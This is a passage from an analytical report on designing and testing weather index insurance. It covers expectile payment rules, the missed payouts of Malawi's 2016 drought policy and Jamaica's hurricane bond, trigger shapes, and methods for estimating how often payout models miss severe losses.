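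The 7,869 county-years are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations would be, because neighbouring counties share the same weather and the test period contains only about 14 seasons. County averages leave out differences between farms, so an individual farmer would gain less. Three of the five most influential measures were from November and December, outside the growing season. Chen and colleagues suggest that water stored in the soil over winter affects the next crop. That makes sense for the winter before planting, but weather after the harvest can't have changed the yield, so a network that relied on it would be using a coincidental correlation.

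A farmer would struggle to check a payment that depends on 72 measures. Chen and colleagues propose a hybrid that pays the higher of two amounts, one from a simple linear contract and one from the network. The linear contract would then set a minimum payment that anyone could calculate by hand. Chen and colleagues describe the hybrid as less than optimal.

*Monopoly Pricing of Weather Index Insurance* uses a different network and a different goal, with data on soybean yields from Iowa. The farmer minimises a mix of the average loss and the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. This gives severe losses extra weight without requiring a utility function.

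The paper compares an ordinary network with a convolutional one. The ordinary network receives the weather measures as one long list. The convolutional network receives them as a grid of measures by month and applies the same small filter across the whole grid. It therefore needs fewer parameters to learn a pattern that spans neighbouring months, which makes it less able to fit noise. The convolutional designs produced smoother payments with less basis risk. They also brought the insurer's profit closer to what it would earn from indemnity insurance. In the paper's model the insurer has no competitors, so some of the benefit of a better index goes to the insurer instead of the farmer.

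Pooled training can also favour the policyholders who need protection least. *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* trains a common index for German solar farms without requiring them to share their loss records. Simply averaging the farms' updates biases the index toward those with stable local weather, because the training score divides each farm's error by a measure of how erratic its losses are. This gives farms with steady losses more influence on the index. The paper recommends corrected ways of combining the updates.

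### Expectile payment rules

Utility training requires assumptions about wealth and risk aversion. An expectile rule needs only a decision about how much worse it is to underpay than to overpay. An expectile is a lopsided version of the mean. The mean of a set of losses is the number y that minimises the average squared distance to them. The expectile at level g, between 0 and 1, minimises the same thing with different weights, where S is the loss:

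g × average of (S − y)² where S is above y, plus (1 − g) × average of (y − S)² where S is below y

Both averages run over all cases, with zeros where the condition doesn't hold. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

g × average underpayment = (1 − g) × average overpayment

At g = 0.5, underpayments and overpayments have equal weight, and the expectile is the ordinary mean. A higher g gives underpayments more weight, which raises the payment until overpayments are large enough to balance them.

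*Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* starts from a weight a on each rupee of underpayment and 1 − a on each rupee of overpayment, and then squares the weighted errors. Squaring also squares the weights, so the best payment for any index value is the expectile of the losses that occur at that value, at level:

g = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

If a rupee of underpayment counts twice as much as a rupee of overpayment, a is 2/3 and g is 0.8. Suppose five units have the same satellite reading, and one has lost Rs 20,000 while the other four have lost nothing. The mean rule pays each unit Rs 4,000, and the expectile rule pays each Rs 10,000. Under the expectile rule, the weighted errors balance because 0.8 times the underpayment of Rs 10,000 equals 0.2 times the total overpayment of Rs 40,000.

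The developer can fit the rule by changing the weights in an ordinary least-squares regression. The target should be the payment due, calculated from each past yield, instead of the yield itself. The next table applies this method to the earlier crop example, again assuming bell curves. It includes the payment to units whose yields the model estimates at 750 kg, though their true yields vary around that figure.

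| Payment rule | Payment at an estimate of 750 kg (Rs) | Share of these units that are underpaid | Average payment over all seasons (Rs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treat the estimate as the yield** | 7,000 | 50% | 900 |
| **Mean payment due (level 0.5)** | 7,500 | 47% | 1,800 |
| **Expectile, level 0.8** | 10,900 | 28% | 3,400 |
| **Stretched estimate** | 18,700 | 4% | 3,300 |

Paying the mean amount due restores the scheme's total payments to the right level, so it is an improvement even for a designer who weights both errors equally. It does much less for the worst-hit farmers, since those with a true yield of 500 kg would still receive only about Rs 7,900 on average, instead of Rs 18,667. The level-0.8 rule raises this to about Rs 11,100 but nearly doubles the cost of the scheme. It even pays about Rs 2,400 when the estimate is 1,000 kg, because a few units with that estimate had a bad harvest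 that the model didn't detect. A contract would probably rule out such payments with a trigger.

No payment rule can distinguish a ruined field from a healthy one if their inputs are identical. Giving severe losses more weight in training only changes how much the insurer pays for both fields, and beyond some point it would be better to spend the extra premium on more informative measurements.

The evidence for expectile rules comes from simulations. In one with 50 farms insured on their combined harvest, the best payment rose more steeply for a farm in the centre of the area than for one at the edge, because the combined harvest predicted the central farm's loss better. Another simulated insurance for companies against cloud computing outages, with a fixed payment for any outage above a set length. When a few outages lasted extremely long, the worst underpayments were far larger than in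 a version with fewer extremes but the same average length and variance.

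## Setting the trigger: drought and hurricane contracts that did not pay

An index insurance contract pays nothing until the loss estimate passes the trigger, however a developer trains the model. In 2016, Malawi's national drought insurance at first paid nothing, although about 6.5 million people needed food aid. In 2024, Jamaica's largest hurricane contract paid nothing after a storm that cost the island almost $1 billion. Neither insurer broke its contract. Malawi's policy was based on a wrong assumption about what farmers were growing, and Jamaica had bought cover for a stronger or closer hurricane than the one that came.

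### Malawi's drought policy

African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency of the African Union with its own insurance company, sells drought cover to governments. Its model, Africa RiskView, turns rainfall into a payment in four steps:

1. It compares satellite estimates of rainfall with the water that a chosen crop needs in each ten-day period of its growth.
2. It compares each district's result for the season with a benchmark for normal conditions.
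3. In districts below the benchmark, it uses fixed data on household vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought has affected.
4. It converts that number into the cost of helping them.

Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid, sets out the terms. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million for the 2015–16 season. Payments would begin when the modelled cost passed $58.58 million, or about 1.39 million people. Above that point:

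payment = 27% × (modelled cost − $58.58 million), up to $30 million

The policy was supposed to pay about once every five years.

Malawi's president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May, the government and UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would need food assistance, a figure they later raised to 6.7 million. They expected the response to cost $395 million. Their estimate of the number of people in need was more than 300 times the model's estimate of 20,594. Those 20,594 people were all in two central districts, but field surveys found the worst hunger in the south.

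African Risk Capacity (2016) found that the satellite rainfall agreed with Malawi's ground records. Household surveys, run with researchers from a university in Lilongwe, then showed that many farmers had switched to maize that matures in 90 days. The model assumed a variety that takes 120 to 140 days, which has more time to recover if rain arrives after a dry spell. Reeves reports that 60% of the crop was the 90-day type, and that correcting this raised the model's count to about 2 million. ARC issued an amended policy, which triggered a payment of $8.1 million.

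Malawi's plan relied on a payment in May 2016 so that food distribution could start by August, but ARC did not announce the payment until November, and the money arrived in January 2017. ARC had no set procedure for reviewing a refusal, so the two sides had to work one out during the emergency.

Changing the maize variety explains only part of the gap, because 2 million is still less than a third of the government's count. The policy's starting point implies a cost of about $42 per person. At that rate, the cost for 6.5 million people would have been $274 million, and Malawi would have received the full $30 million. But the policy covered only the current season's drought, while the government also counted people left hungry by earlier droughts, floods or high food prices. Nobody has published a breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap was error.

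ARC's benchmark probably contributed to the missed payout in Malawi. It was the median of the previous five seasons, most of which had been dry. Suppose those seasons scored 70, 72, 75, 90 and 100, where 100 means the crop got all the water it needed. The median is 75, so a season that scores 76 counts as normal even though the crop lacked about a quarter of the water it needed. India's crop insurance reduces this problem by dropping the two worst of seven years from its benchmark. In Malawi, only two districts fell below the benchmark, and the model counted no one outside them as affected.

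The model also left out the season's high temperatures, which dry out crops faster, and assumed that farmers would sow as soon as 20 mm of rain fell in ten days, even if a dry spell followed. In a private presentation that Reeves quotes, ARC called the result a "perfect storm", in which errors that usually cancel out had all gone in the same direction. In an earlier check, ARC had found that changing the maize variety raised the count, but not enough to trigger a payment. ARC's public explanation, that the variety alone was at fault, is therefore probably too simple.

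The index also ranked Malawi's bad years in the wrong order. ARC calculated that the same cover would have paid $15.6 million for the 2014–15 season, when 2.8 million people needed food aid. After a correction, ARC paid about half that amount for a season when 6.7 million people needed food aid.

Malawi did not renew the policy for the next season but later returned to ARC. After a more recent El Niño drought, the country received $11.2 million, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*.

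An earlier Malawian contract had a different fault. For four years, the government bought rainfall cover on international markets, with support from the World Bank and Britain's aid department. Reeves reports that it never paid, despite droughts, because the index was a national average and it always rained enough somewhere. If one of three equal regions gets half its normal rain and the other two get 10% more than normal, the national figure is still 90% of normal, however accurate the rainfall data. Malawian officials later wanted separate ARC cover for each region. Kenya did buy such cover for its drylands, but ARC said the parties in Malawi's case never discussed the idea thoroughly.

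### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money for several years in return for high interest, and lose some or all of that money to the insured country if a specified disaster occurs. The World Bank issued one for Jamaica in 2024, providing $150 million of hurricane cover over four seasons. *World Bank should course-correct for more flexible CAT bond trigger conditions* (Ahmed and Rambarran, 2024) puts the cost to Jamaica at $10.5 million a year.

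The trigger depends on the storm's path and its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. The contract divides Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. If the centre of a storm passes through a box with its pressure at or below the threshold, Jamaica receives at least 30% of the $150 million, or $45 million. The payment rises in a straight line to 100% as the pressure falls further.

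Hurricane Beryl passed 15–20 nautical miles south of Jamaica on 3 July 2024. The official US report, *Hurricane Beryl* (Beven, Fritz and Alaka, 2025), gives its central pressure as 959 to 960 millibars (mb) around that time. *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, from Artemis, a news service that covers catastrophe bonds, reports that the storm crossed two boxes with thresholds of 950 mb and 940 mb. A neighbouring box had a threshold of 960 mb. If Beryl had passed through that box at 959 mb, Jamaica would have received about $45 million.

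Accounts of the near miss differ. A fund manager quoted by Insurance Journal (2024) counted six boxes instead of two, but agreed that Beryl did not reach the required pressure in any of them. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) quotes Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's as saying the pressure was "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones". By Artemis' figures, the pressure was at least 9 mb too high when the storm was closest. Beryl had been at 952 mb about six hours earlier, which may explain Muir-Wood's smaller figure.

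Jamaica's government understood what the bond covered. Before Beryl, the finance minister had described it as protection against a direct hit by a high-intensity hurricane. Two days after the storm, the minister said in the Ministry of Finance's *Update on the disaster risk financing instruments* (2024) that the bond was for a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane making landfall. Artemis reports that the modelled chance of any payment was 2.34% a year, or about once in 43 years, which works out to 9% over four seasons.

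Ahmed and Rambarran still consider the trigger too rigid. They note that Jamaica's first bond paid nothing for hurricanes Grace and Ian, and propose adding softer conditions, such as the declaration of a state of emergency. The bond might then have paid out for Beryl, but the government would have a financial reason to declare emergencies, and investors would charge for that risk. Even Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024), which is highly critical of the bond, acknowledges a trade-off between its cost and the likelihood of a payout.

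The existing cover was already expensive. Jamaica was paying $10.5 million a year, about 4.7 times the modelled average annual payout of $2.25 million (1.5% of $150 million). If investors kept the same multiple, a trigger that doubled the average payout would raise the annual cost to $21 million.

Hurricane Melissa, the kind of storm the bond was meant for, made landfall in Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with a central pressure of 892 mb. Nine days later, the firm appointed to calculate the payout confirmed that the full $150 million was due, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026).

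Jamaica also had policies with CCRIF, a regional insurance pool for Caribbean governments, which paid after both storms. CCRIF bases its payments on a model that estimates losses from the storm's intensity and the property exposed to it. The table combines its payments with the bond's. The loss estimate for Melissa comes from The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026).

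| | Beryl, 2024 | Melissa, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimated losses in Jamaica** | $995 million | $8.8 billion |
| **Catastrophe bond** | $0 | $150 million |
| **CCRIF cyclone policy** | $16.3 million | $70.8 million |
| **CCRIF rainfall policy** | $10.3 million | $21.1 million |
| **Total payment as a share of losses** | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The total covered almost the same share of losses both times. Without the bond, the share after Melissa would have been 1%, so the bond did what the government had bought it to do. If Beryl had triggered the minimum payment of $45 million, at most $105 million of the bond's $150 million would have been left for Melissa, unless Jamaica had bought more cover.

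Neither total came close to paying for reconstruction. After Beryl, Jamaica's government could also draw on reserve funds worth roughly $28 million and a much larger credit line.

### Finding the fault

Changing one part of a contract at a time and recalculating the payment can show a designer why the contract did not pay for a loss. The table does this for Malawi's ARC policy and Jamaica's bond.

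| Possible fault | Malawi, 2015–16 | Jamaica after Beryl |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong input** | No sign of one. Satellite rainfall matched ground records. | No sign of one. The final pressure figures were close to the first reports. |
| **Wrong model assumption** | Yes. The model assumed slow-growing maize, and other assumptions may have added to the error. | The contract contained no loss model, but its boxes were a crude guide to damage from a storm offshore. |
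| **Trigger set for rarer events than the buyer expected** | Probably. A run of dry years made the benchmark harder to fall below. | Not for the finance ministry, though critics expected the bond to pay for a storm like Beryl. |
| **Contract worked as written** | Yes. No payment was due until ARC amended the policy. | Yes. |

ARC and Reeves classify the maize error differently. ARC called it a problem with national input data and said its model was sound, while Reeves treats it as a defect in the model. The distinction affects who is responsible, because Malawi had helped to choose the settings. The error is better described as a wrong assumption, since no instrument had given a false reading. ARC and the government had agreed on a growing period, and nobody had checked it against what farmers were planting.

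Even when a contract works as written, its trigger may have been a poor choice. Reeves cites a cost-benefit analysis of ARC by Clarke and Hill (2013), who assumed that each dollar of payout would cost $1.50. On that basis, a policy that paid more often than once in six years was worse value than giving governments the premium money directly. Malawi's policy was designed to pay every five years, which was slightly too often by that standard even if its model had been accurate. Jamaica's rare trigger was better suited to insurance, but it meant that the bond would pay nothing for most damaging storms.

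Jamaica's new bond, issued in 2026, provides $200 million and has a 3.86% chance of paying in any year, or about once in 26 years. The World Bank also hired a different firm to model the risk, so part of the increase in the chance of payment may come from a different estimate of hurricane risk rather than an easier trigger.

### Step or slope

The shape of the payment function determines how much a small error matters near the trigger. The payment can jump to the full sum at the trigger, or start at zero and grow. Jamaica's bond combines the two, jumping from nothing to $45 million and then sloping up to $150 million. A difference of one millibar, or a few kilometres in the storm's path, can therefore change the payment by $45 million. Malawi's policy had only a slope, so an extra $1 million of modelled cost just above the starting point added $270,000.

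Suppose a policy's trigger is a 30% loss. The step version pays $1,000 for any estimated loss of 30% or more, while the sloping version rises from zero at 30% to $1,000 at 60%. The estimates are right on average but have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points, and the errors follow a bell curve. The chance of refusal is the chance that the estimate falls below 30%:

chance of refusal = Φ((30 − true loss) / 10)

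Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The table also shows the average gap, in either direction, between the payment made and the payment due.

| True loss | Chance of refusal | Step: payment due | Step: average gap | Slope: payment due | Slope: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 69% | $0 | $309 | $0 | $66 |
| **35%** | 31% | $1,000 | $309 | $167 | $199 |
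| **50%** | 2% | $1,000 | $23 | $667 | $235 |

The chance of refusal is the same for both versions. At a true loss of 25%, refusal is correct, but 31% of claimants pass the trigger and receive an unneeded payment. At 35%, nearly a third of claimants wrongly receive nothing. Each of them loses $1,000 under the step but only $167 under the slope.

At 50%, the step is more reliable. Almost everybody receives the full $1,000, because an error of a few points doesn't change the payment, whereas under the slope every error does. A step can therefore suit a scheme whose main aim is to get a fixed sum to people with severe losses, provided that the trigger is well below those losses. However, it pays more in total than a slope with the same trigger, so the premium would be higher.

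Starting payments at a lower loss costs less with a slope than with a step. If the slope began at a 20% loss, the chance of refusing a claimant whose true loss was 35% would fall from 31% to 7%. A claimant whose estimated loss was 25% would receive $125, compared with $1,000 if the designer moved the step to 20%.

These figures assume that the estimates are right on average at every level of loss. A model whose estimates are compressed toward the mean does much worse. Suppose the average loss is 10%, and the model's estimates differ from that average by only half as much as the true losses do, with the same scatter as before. A true loss of 50% then produces an average estimate of 30%, and the chance of refusal rises from 2% to 50%. For a true loss of 35%, the chance of refusal is 77%.

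No payment shape could have fixed Malawi's original policy. Payments that rise gradually from the trigger limit the damage from small errors near it, but the model estimated that about 20,000 people were affected, and payments started at 1.39 million.

### What a learned model would remove or hide

Whether a learned model would have detected Malawi's drought depends on its inputs. A model that used the greenness of maize fields late in the season could have detected the failing crop without data on its variety. A model that used only rainfall would have needed recent harvests of 90-day maize in its training data. If most of its examples came from years when farmers planted slower-growing varieties, it would have predicted a recovery after late rain, as Africa RiskView did.

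That mistake would also have been harder to find in a neural network. Africa RiskView had a setting for the length of the growing season, so investigators could change it and recalculate the payment. A neural network would spread the same assumption across thousands of fitted numbers. ARC suggested that the wrong maize variety may have gone unnoticed because its staff had concentrated on matching past droughts instead of current farming. Training a model on historical losses carries the same risk, since a good match with the past can hide a change in what farmers plant.

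A developer could also train a model directly on the number of people who needed food aid. The model could then account for food prices and earlier disasters, which ARC's model left out. But a country produces only one national count a year, and even district counts from the same drought are closely related, so the model would have very few bad years to learn from. A contract based on it would also cover more than drought, and the premium would have to reflect that.

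A learned estimate of damage could remove the sharp boundaries between boxes in Jamaica's contract. Beryl's payment would have depended on estimated damage across the island rather than on which side of a line the storm's centre passed. The designer would still have to choose how much damage triggers a payment, and a trigger set to pay once in 43 years would exclude most storms. A learned model would also not have fixed Malawi's earlier rainfall contract if the payment still depended on a national average.

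Faulty inputs could also become harder to notice. A rain gauge that stops reporting leaves a gap in the record, but a model that fills in missing data can still produce a plausible loss estimate. A contract therefore needs to specify which data sources count, which version of each to use, and what happens when one is missing. Payout decisions on older catastrophe bonds sometimes had to wait weeks or months for final storm data, which could include revisions. Jamaica's 2024 bond used preliminary tracking data available soon after the storm, which Artemis notes allowed a faster decision. If a learned model combined dozens of sources, the contract would have to specify whether to use early or revised data for each one.

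The grid also let outsiders check the result quickly, which would be harder with a learned estimate. Within hours of Beryl passing, Artemis and its contacts had plotted the storm's path against the boxes and concluded that the bond would not pay.

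## Testing the model before launch and after every season

ARC's staff had concentrated on matching their model to past droughts, but it still missed the drought in Malawi. Anyone who buys or approves a payout model needs to know how often it would miss a severe loss in a season that wasn't used to build it. Columbia SIPA (2025), a public policy school that developed an assessment method with the International Finance Corporation, reports that governments, donors and agribusinesses often have no clear way to judge an insurance product before they commit money to it.

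### Defining a missed loss

Before seeing any results, the buyer should write down what counts as a severe loss, what counts as an adequate payment, and what share of severe losses the model may miss. If these choices come later, it is easy to pick definitions that make the model look good.

Morsink and colleagues give the loss of more than 70% of an average harvest as an example of a severe loss, but they treat the cut-off as a policy decision. It could be set where families start selling assets or taking children out of school. *Measuring Index Insurance Quality* (2017) uses a minimum income instead. By that standard, a product fails entirely when it does not compensate a large loss and leaves the farmer below that income.

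A drought policy pays nothing for losses from locusts or floods, so Morsink and colleagues recommend calculating one miss rate for the insured cause and another for all causes. The insurer will care most about missed droughts, but a government that bought the cover to reduce poverty should care about harvests ruined by any cause.

The definition of an adequate payment can also change the result. The Indian weather products missed 51% of severe losses if a payment had to be larger than the commercial premium, but only 33% if any payment counted. (The lower figure also comes from a smoothed curve instead of a direct count.)

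### Holding out whole years and areas

Developers test a model on records kept out of its training. They often choose these records at random, which makes the test too easy. Suppose a drought halves the harvest in 50 neighbouring villages and the developer keeps a random fifth of the records for testing. About 40 of the villages end up in the training data and 10 in the test. The model can learn the drought's effect from the 40 and then estimate the other 10 accurately, but it will have no harvest records from next year's drought to learn from when it estimates those losses.

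In *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026) report that their combined model seemed to explain 99% of the variation in wheat and maize yields. They then discovered that their 414 records covered only 46 different harvests, because a merge with temperature data had left nine copies of each. The random split had put copies of the same harvest in both the training and the test data. When they held out whole years instead, the R² of one component model fell from 0.994 to −0.20, which means it did worse than guessing the average yield every time.

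The most accurate method was a straight line through each crop's past yields. On a longer set of records, its typical error was 0.29 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.84 to 1.06 for models that were not given the year. But the line would not work as an index, because it predicts a normal harvest every year and so would never trigger a payment.

Holding out whole areas matters as well as holding out whole years. Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, tested satellite models on 6,404 maize yields from five African countries. With random splits, R² was between 0.17 and 0.30. When Adjei held out one country at a time, it was between −0.09 and −0.03. Much of the problem came from differences in average yield, which ranged from 1,256 kg per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 kg in Rwanda. A model can't learn one country's average from data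 on the others. An insurer with good records of local average yields could avoid part of this problem by predicting departures from the average.

The test should match how the scheme will use the model. If the model will run next year in districts that supplied training data, the developer should hold out years. If the scheme will expand into new districts, the developer should hold out districts and years together. In either case, the developer must use only the training records to calculate average yields, choose weather measures and derive anything else from the data.

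One way to test a model is to leave out each year in turn and train on all the others. This uses nearly all of a short history for training, but it lets the model learn from harvests that came after the one it is predicting. A stricter method trains only on earlier years and moves forward one season at a time. Fofanah (2026), in *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?*, used this method for Sierra Leone's rice harvests from 2018 to 2024. Models that used only crop statistics were no more accurate than assuming that this year's yield would equal last year's. A model with rainfall and temperature data reduced the typical error by a third, from 428 to 284 kg per hectare.

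The held-out years also need to include disasters. Gupta, Ming and Mohler (2026), in *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought*, tested models of US maize yields on 2012, when drought produced weather outside the range in the training data. *VITA* (2025) describes a test on the five most extreme years for each crop between 2000 and 2018, but a test of a payout model should count only the bad ones, and two of the years listed, 2004 and 2009, were extreme because conditions were good.

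Developers can also spoil a test by using it too often. If they try 24 models on the same held-out years and keep the best, some of its success will be luck. Kenduiywo and colleagues mainly judged their 24 Kenyan indices on the data they had fitted them to. When they tested the indices on held-out data, the average R² fell from 0.36 to 0.28, and the average share of a perfect contract's benefit that the indices provided fell from 30% to 27%. Ideally, someone other than the developer would hold back a final set of years and use it only once.

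Photographs can leak from training data into test data, just as harvest records can. Asif and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise diseased maize leaves, and it correctly classified 99.87% of held-out images from the same collection. They then looked for new images in a second public collection, but the classifier had already trained on most of them. After they removed the near-duplicates, it recognised 96.4% of the remaining diseased leaves. An insurer that tests a model on claimants' photographs should keep all the pictures of one farm in either the training set or the test set.

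### Breaking down the errors

A model can score well overall and still work badly for some groups, so the tester should report missed losses separately by region, crop and farm size. In Madhya Pradesh, for example, the soybean estimates were mostly above the crop cuts in one group of districts and mostly below them in another.

Small farms are at particular risk because their fields are harder to pick out in satellite images. The slides in *Training Workshop to PMFBY Stake holders* allow a YES-TECH crop map to miss up to 20% of the crop. Suppose an area has 800 large fields and 200 small ones, and the map misses 5% of the large fields and 55% of the small ones. The map still passes because it misses 150 of the 1,000 fields, or 15%.

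The last step is to convert the errors into money. The tester runs the measured losses and the model's estimates through the same payment function, and reports how much people with severe losses were underpaid and how much went to people with no loss. The report should also include the delay before payment. Morsink and colleagues point out that even a reliable product has little value to a poor family if the money arrives after they have sold their assets.

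### The catastrophic performance ratio

Morsink and colleagues propose a measure of what buyers get back for each dollar of premium when they need it most:

catastrophic performance ratio = average payment after a catastrophic loss / commercial premium

The average payment includes farmers who received nothing. Suppose the premium is $100 and ten farmers lose their whole crop. Six of them receive $500 and four receive nothing, so the average payment is $300 and its ratio to the premium is 3.

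For the Indian weather products, the average payment in areas that had lost 70% of the normal harvest was 1.01 times the premium. Because the yields were subdistrict averages, this ratio was probably lower for individual farmers.

A product can be tested by dividing its average payment in catastrophic years by its average payment in all years, and then by the pricing multiple. If the resulting ratio is below 1 for losses of every size, the product fails the test that Clarke applied to maize insurance, and no risk-averse person should buy it. The maize products Clarke tested paid 1.75 times their average in the worst years, so at a pricing multiple of 1.2 their ratio would have been about 1.5.

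Morsink and colleagues give 1.1 as an example of a poor ratio and 6 as an example of a good one, for a product that pays out 80% of its premiums on average. But the highest possible ratio depends on how often catastrophes occur. If they come every five years, such a product can't exceed 4, even if it pays out only in catastrophe years. A ratio of 6 is possible only if they come at most about once every seven and a half years. The ratio is therefore best for comparing products that cover similar risks.

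Kenduiywo and colleagues object that such measures cover only the worst years and leave out the harm from unneeded payments. This objection is only partly fair, because unneeded payments normally raise the premium and so reduce the ratio. A more serious problem is that averages hide missed losses. A contract that pays every victim half of their loss has the same ratio as one that pays half of the victims in full and the others nothing. Morsink and colleagues recommend reporting the miss rate next to the ratio, which shows this difference.

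### The minimum quality standard

Carter (2019), in *The Economics of Contract Quality*, shows how to calculate whether a contract meets the minimum quality standard that Carter and Chiu proposed. It meets the standard if the buyer's certainty equivalent is at least as high with the insurance as without it.

In Carter's example, a farm household earns $1,000 in four years out of five and $250 in the fifth. Insurance pays $400 in a bad year and costs $120 a year, which is 50% more than the expected payout. Without insurance, the household's average income is $850, but its certainty equivalent (the guaranteed income it would value equally) is $730.

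The table extends the example to contracts that miss some bad years. As in Clarke's model, each missed loss comes with one unneeded payment, so the premium stays at $120. The relative risk aversion is 1.23, the value that reproduces Carter's $730.

| Share of bad years missed | Catastrophic performance ratio | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| **No insurance** | – | $730 |
| **0%** | 3.3 | $791 |
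| **20%** | 2.7 | $746 |
| **40%** | 2.0 | $705 |
| **50%** | 1.7 | $685 |

On these assumptions, the contract fails the standard if it misses more than about 28% of bad years. Carter puts the limit close to 50%, which seems too high for these numbers. If the contract misses 40% of bad years, households still get back twice their premium in the average bad year, but they would be better off without the insurance. A contract can therefore have a catastrophic performance ratio above 1 and still do harm.

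The standard requires data on household income as well as on harvests, but Carter and Chiu report that collecting these data from about 600 households in Nepal cost only about $15,000. A tester should also repeat the calculation for several levels of risk aversion, including high ones.

The contract that misses 20% of bad years passes the test, but it provides only about a quarter of the benefit of a perfect contract. The acceptable miss rate should therefore be well below the rate at which the insurance starts to do harm.

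### What an average error of 20% can hide

India's standard for YES-TECH covers accuracy rather than harm. According to the workshop slides, an expert committee found that all the methods it tested performed similarly across most of the area, with an error margin of 20%. Insurers in Madhya Pradesh spoke of errors of 20–30%.

An average error of 20% does not limit how large the error can be for the worst-hit units, so a farmer with a ruined crop could still go unpaid. A maximum error of 20% would rule that out, because an estimate that is 20% too high can cancel a payment only if the true yield is no more than 17% below the trigger. For a 30% error, the figure is 23%.

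Suppose the trigger is 900 kg per hectare. In an area of 100 units, 90 harvest 1,000 kg per hectare and 10 harvest 400 kg. The table compares two models with the same average error.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimates for the 90 normal units** | 800 or 1,200 kg | 944 or 1,056 kg |
| **Estimates for the 10 ruined units** | 320 or 480 kg | 1,000 kg |
| **Average error** | 20% | 20% |
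| **Severe losses missed** | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| **Normal units that receive a payment** | 45 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

Model A triggers payments to every ruined unit, but also small payments to half of the normal ones. Model B triggers no payments at all, yet its estimates are within 6% of the true yield in 90 of the 100 units, so it would look excellent by any measure of accuracy across most of the area.

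In Sierra Leone, a model reduced the average error in predicted rice yields by a third but missed the year when farmers would have most needed a payment. The country's yield collapsed to 786 kg per hectare in 2018, while the model predicted 1,391 kg. Fofanah attributes the collapse to institutional problems, not the weather, so rainfall and temperature data could not have revealed it.

### How many bad years a test needs

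Suppose a model catches all five severe losses in its test data. That sounds like a miss rate of zero, but a model that misses 20% of severe losses has a one in three chance of catching five in a row. Even a model that misses 45% would do so 5% of the time. The highest miss rate that we can't rule out with 95% confidence after n independent losses and no misses is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent severe losses, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
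|---|---|
| **5** | 45% |
| **10** | 26% |
| **20** | 14% |
| **59** | 5% |

A single miss raises the number of losses needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 93. A district with one severe loss every five years would need nearly 300 years to record 59 severe losses.

Morsink and colleagues recommend pooling data from many similar products, because farming would change completely before a single product had built up enough claims. But districts hit by one drought are not independent events. If the model misjudges the drought in one district, it will probably misjudge it next door for the same reason. A common approximation for the number of independent events is:

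n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of district losses, k is the number of districts in each drought, and ρ is the correlation between misses in districts hit by the same drought. Suppose five droughts each hit 12 districts and the model catches all 60 losses. If misses were independent, the upper limit on the miss rate would be just below 5%. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 losses give as much information as about nine independent ones, and the limit is 28%. If the model always catches or misses a drought in all 12 districts together, they count as only five, and the limit is 45% again.

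The evidence from real programmes is also weaker than it looks, because losses in the same year may not be independent. The Indian products missed 75 of 148 severe losses. If each loss were independent, the margin of error on that miss rate would be about 8 percentage points either way. But all the losses occurred in one state over nine years, and a correlation of 0.2 within each year would double the margin to about 16 points. Even then, the miss rate would be high enough to show that the products were unreliable.

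A test before launch is much better at rejecting a bad model than at proving a good one. A model that misses half of all severe losses has only a 3% chance of catching five in a row. For a model that passes, the developer should publish the upper limit on the miss rate as well as the measured rate. If that limit is far above the acceptable miss rate, the scheme can start in a small area or keep the old method running alongside the model until the model has been tested in more bad seasons.

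### A random ground sample each season

After launch, field staff can measure losses in a random sample of places every season. Complaints are a poor substitute, because people who were overpaid rarely complain and some people whose losses the model missed don't know how to.

The sample has to include places where the model triggered no payout. Suppose a drought ruins the crop in 100 of 1,000 insurance units, and the model triggers payouts for 80 of them and no others. The 20 missed units are among the 920 that received nothing. If field staff visit 40 of the 920 at random, they have about a 40% chance of finding none of the 20. If they visit 300, they should find six or seven.

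This takes a lot of work because a reliable average for one unit requires several crop cuts. Covering 300 units at eight cuts each would take 2,400 cuts. Madhya Pradesh's 300 to 400 special cuts would cover only 40 to 50 units. That may be enough to show that the estimates are too high on average, but not to measure the miss rate. Staff could find more missed losses with the same effort by sampling more heavily where rainfall data or complaints suggest trouble. Analysts would then have to give those units less weight to avoid biasing the estimate.

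A random sample from one drought season is reliable evidence about that season, but it counts as only one observation for predicting how the model will perform in the next drought.

### Keeping the model and its inputs fixed

Indian states have to announce their type of model at the start of the season, but the type alone does not determine the payments. The developer should also deposit the code, the fitted numbers, the exact data sources and the payment function with an independent party before the season begins. Anyone could check afterwards whether the scheme used that version.

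Under YES-TECH, a mentor agency can reject a model's results and help the developer improve them. Rejection could catch a serious mistake, but by then everyone can estimate what the claims will cost. The grounds for rejection should therefore be written down before the season starts, and the original estimates should stay on record. When the developer updates the model between seasons, running the old and new versions on data from the same past years will show whose payments change.

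Input data can change even if the model does not. Asif and colleagues found two versions of Pakistan's national pesticide figures, both of which trace back to the UN's food agency. One gives less than a tonne for 2013 and the other 26,702 tonnes. A model that relied on this series could produce very different estimates after a routine data update.

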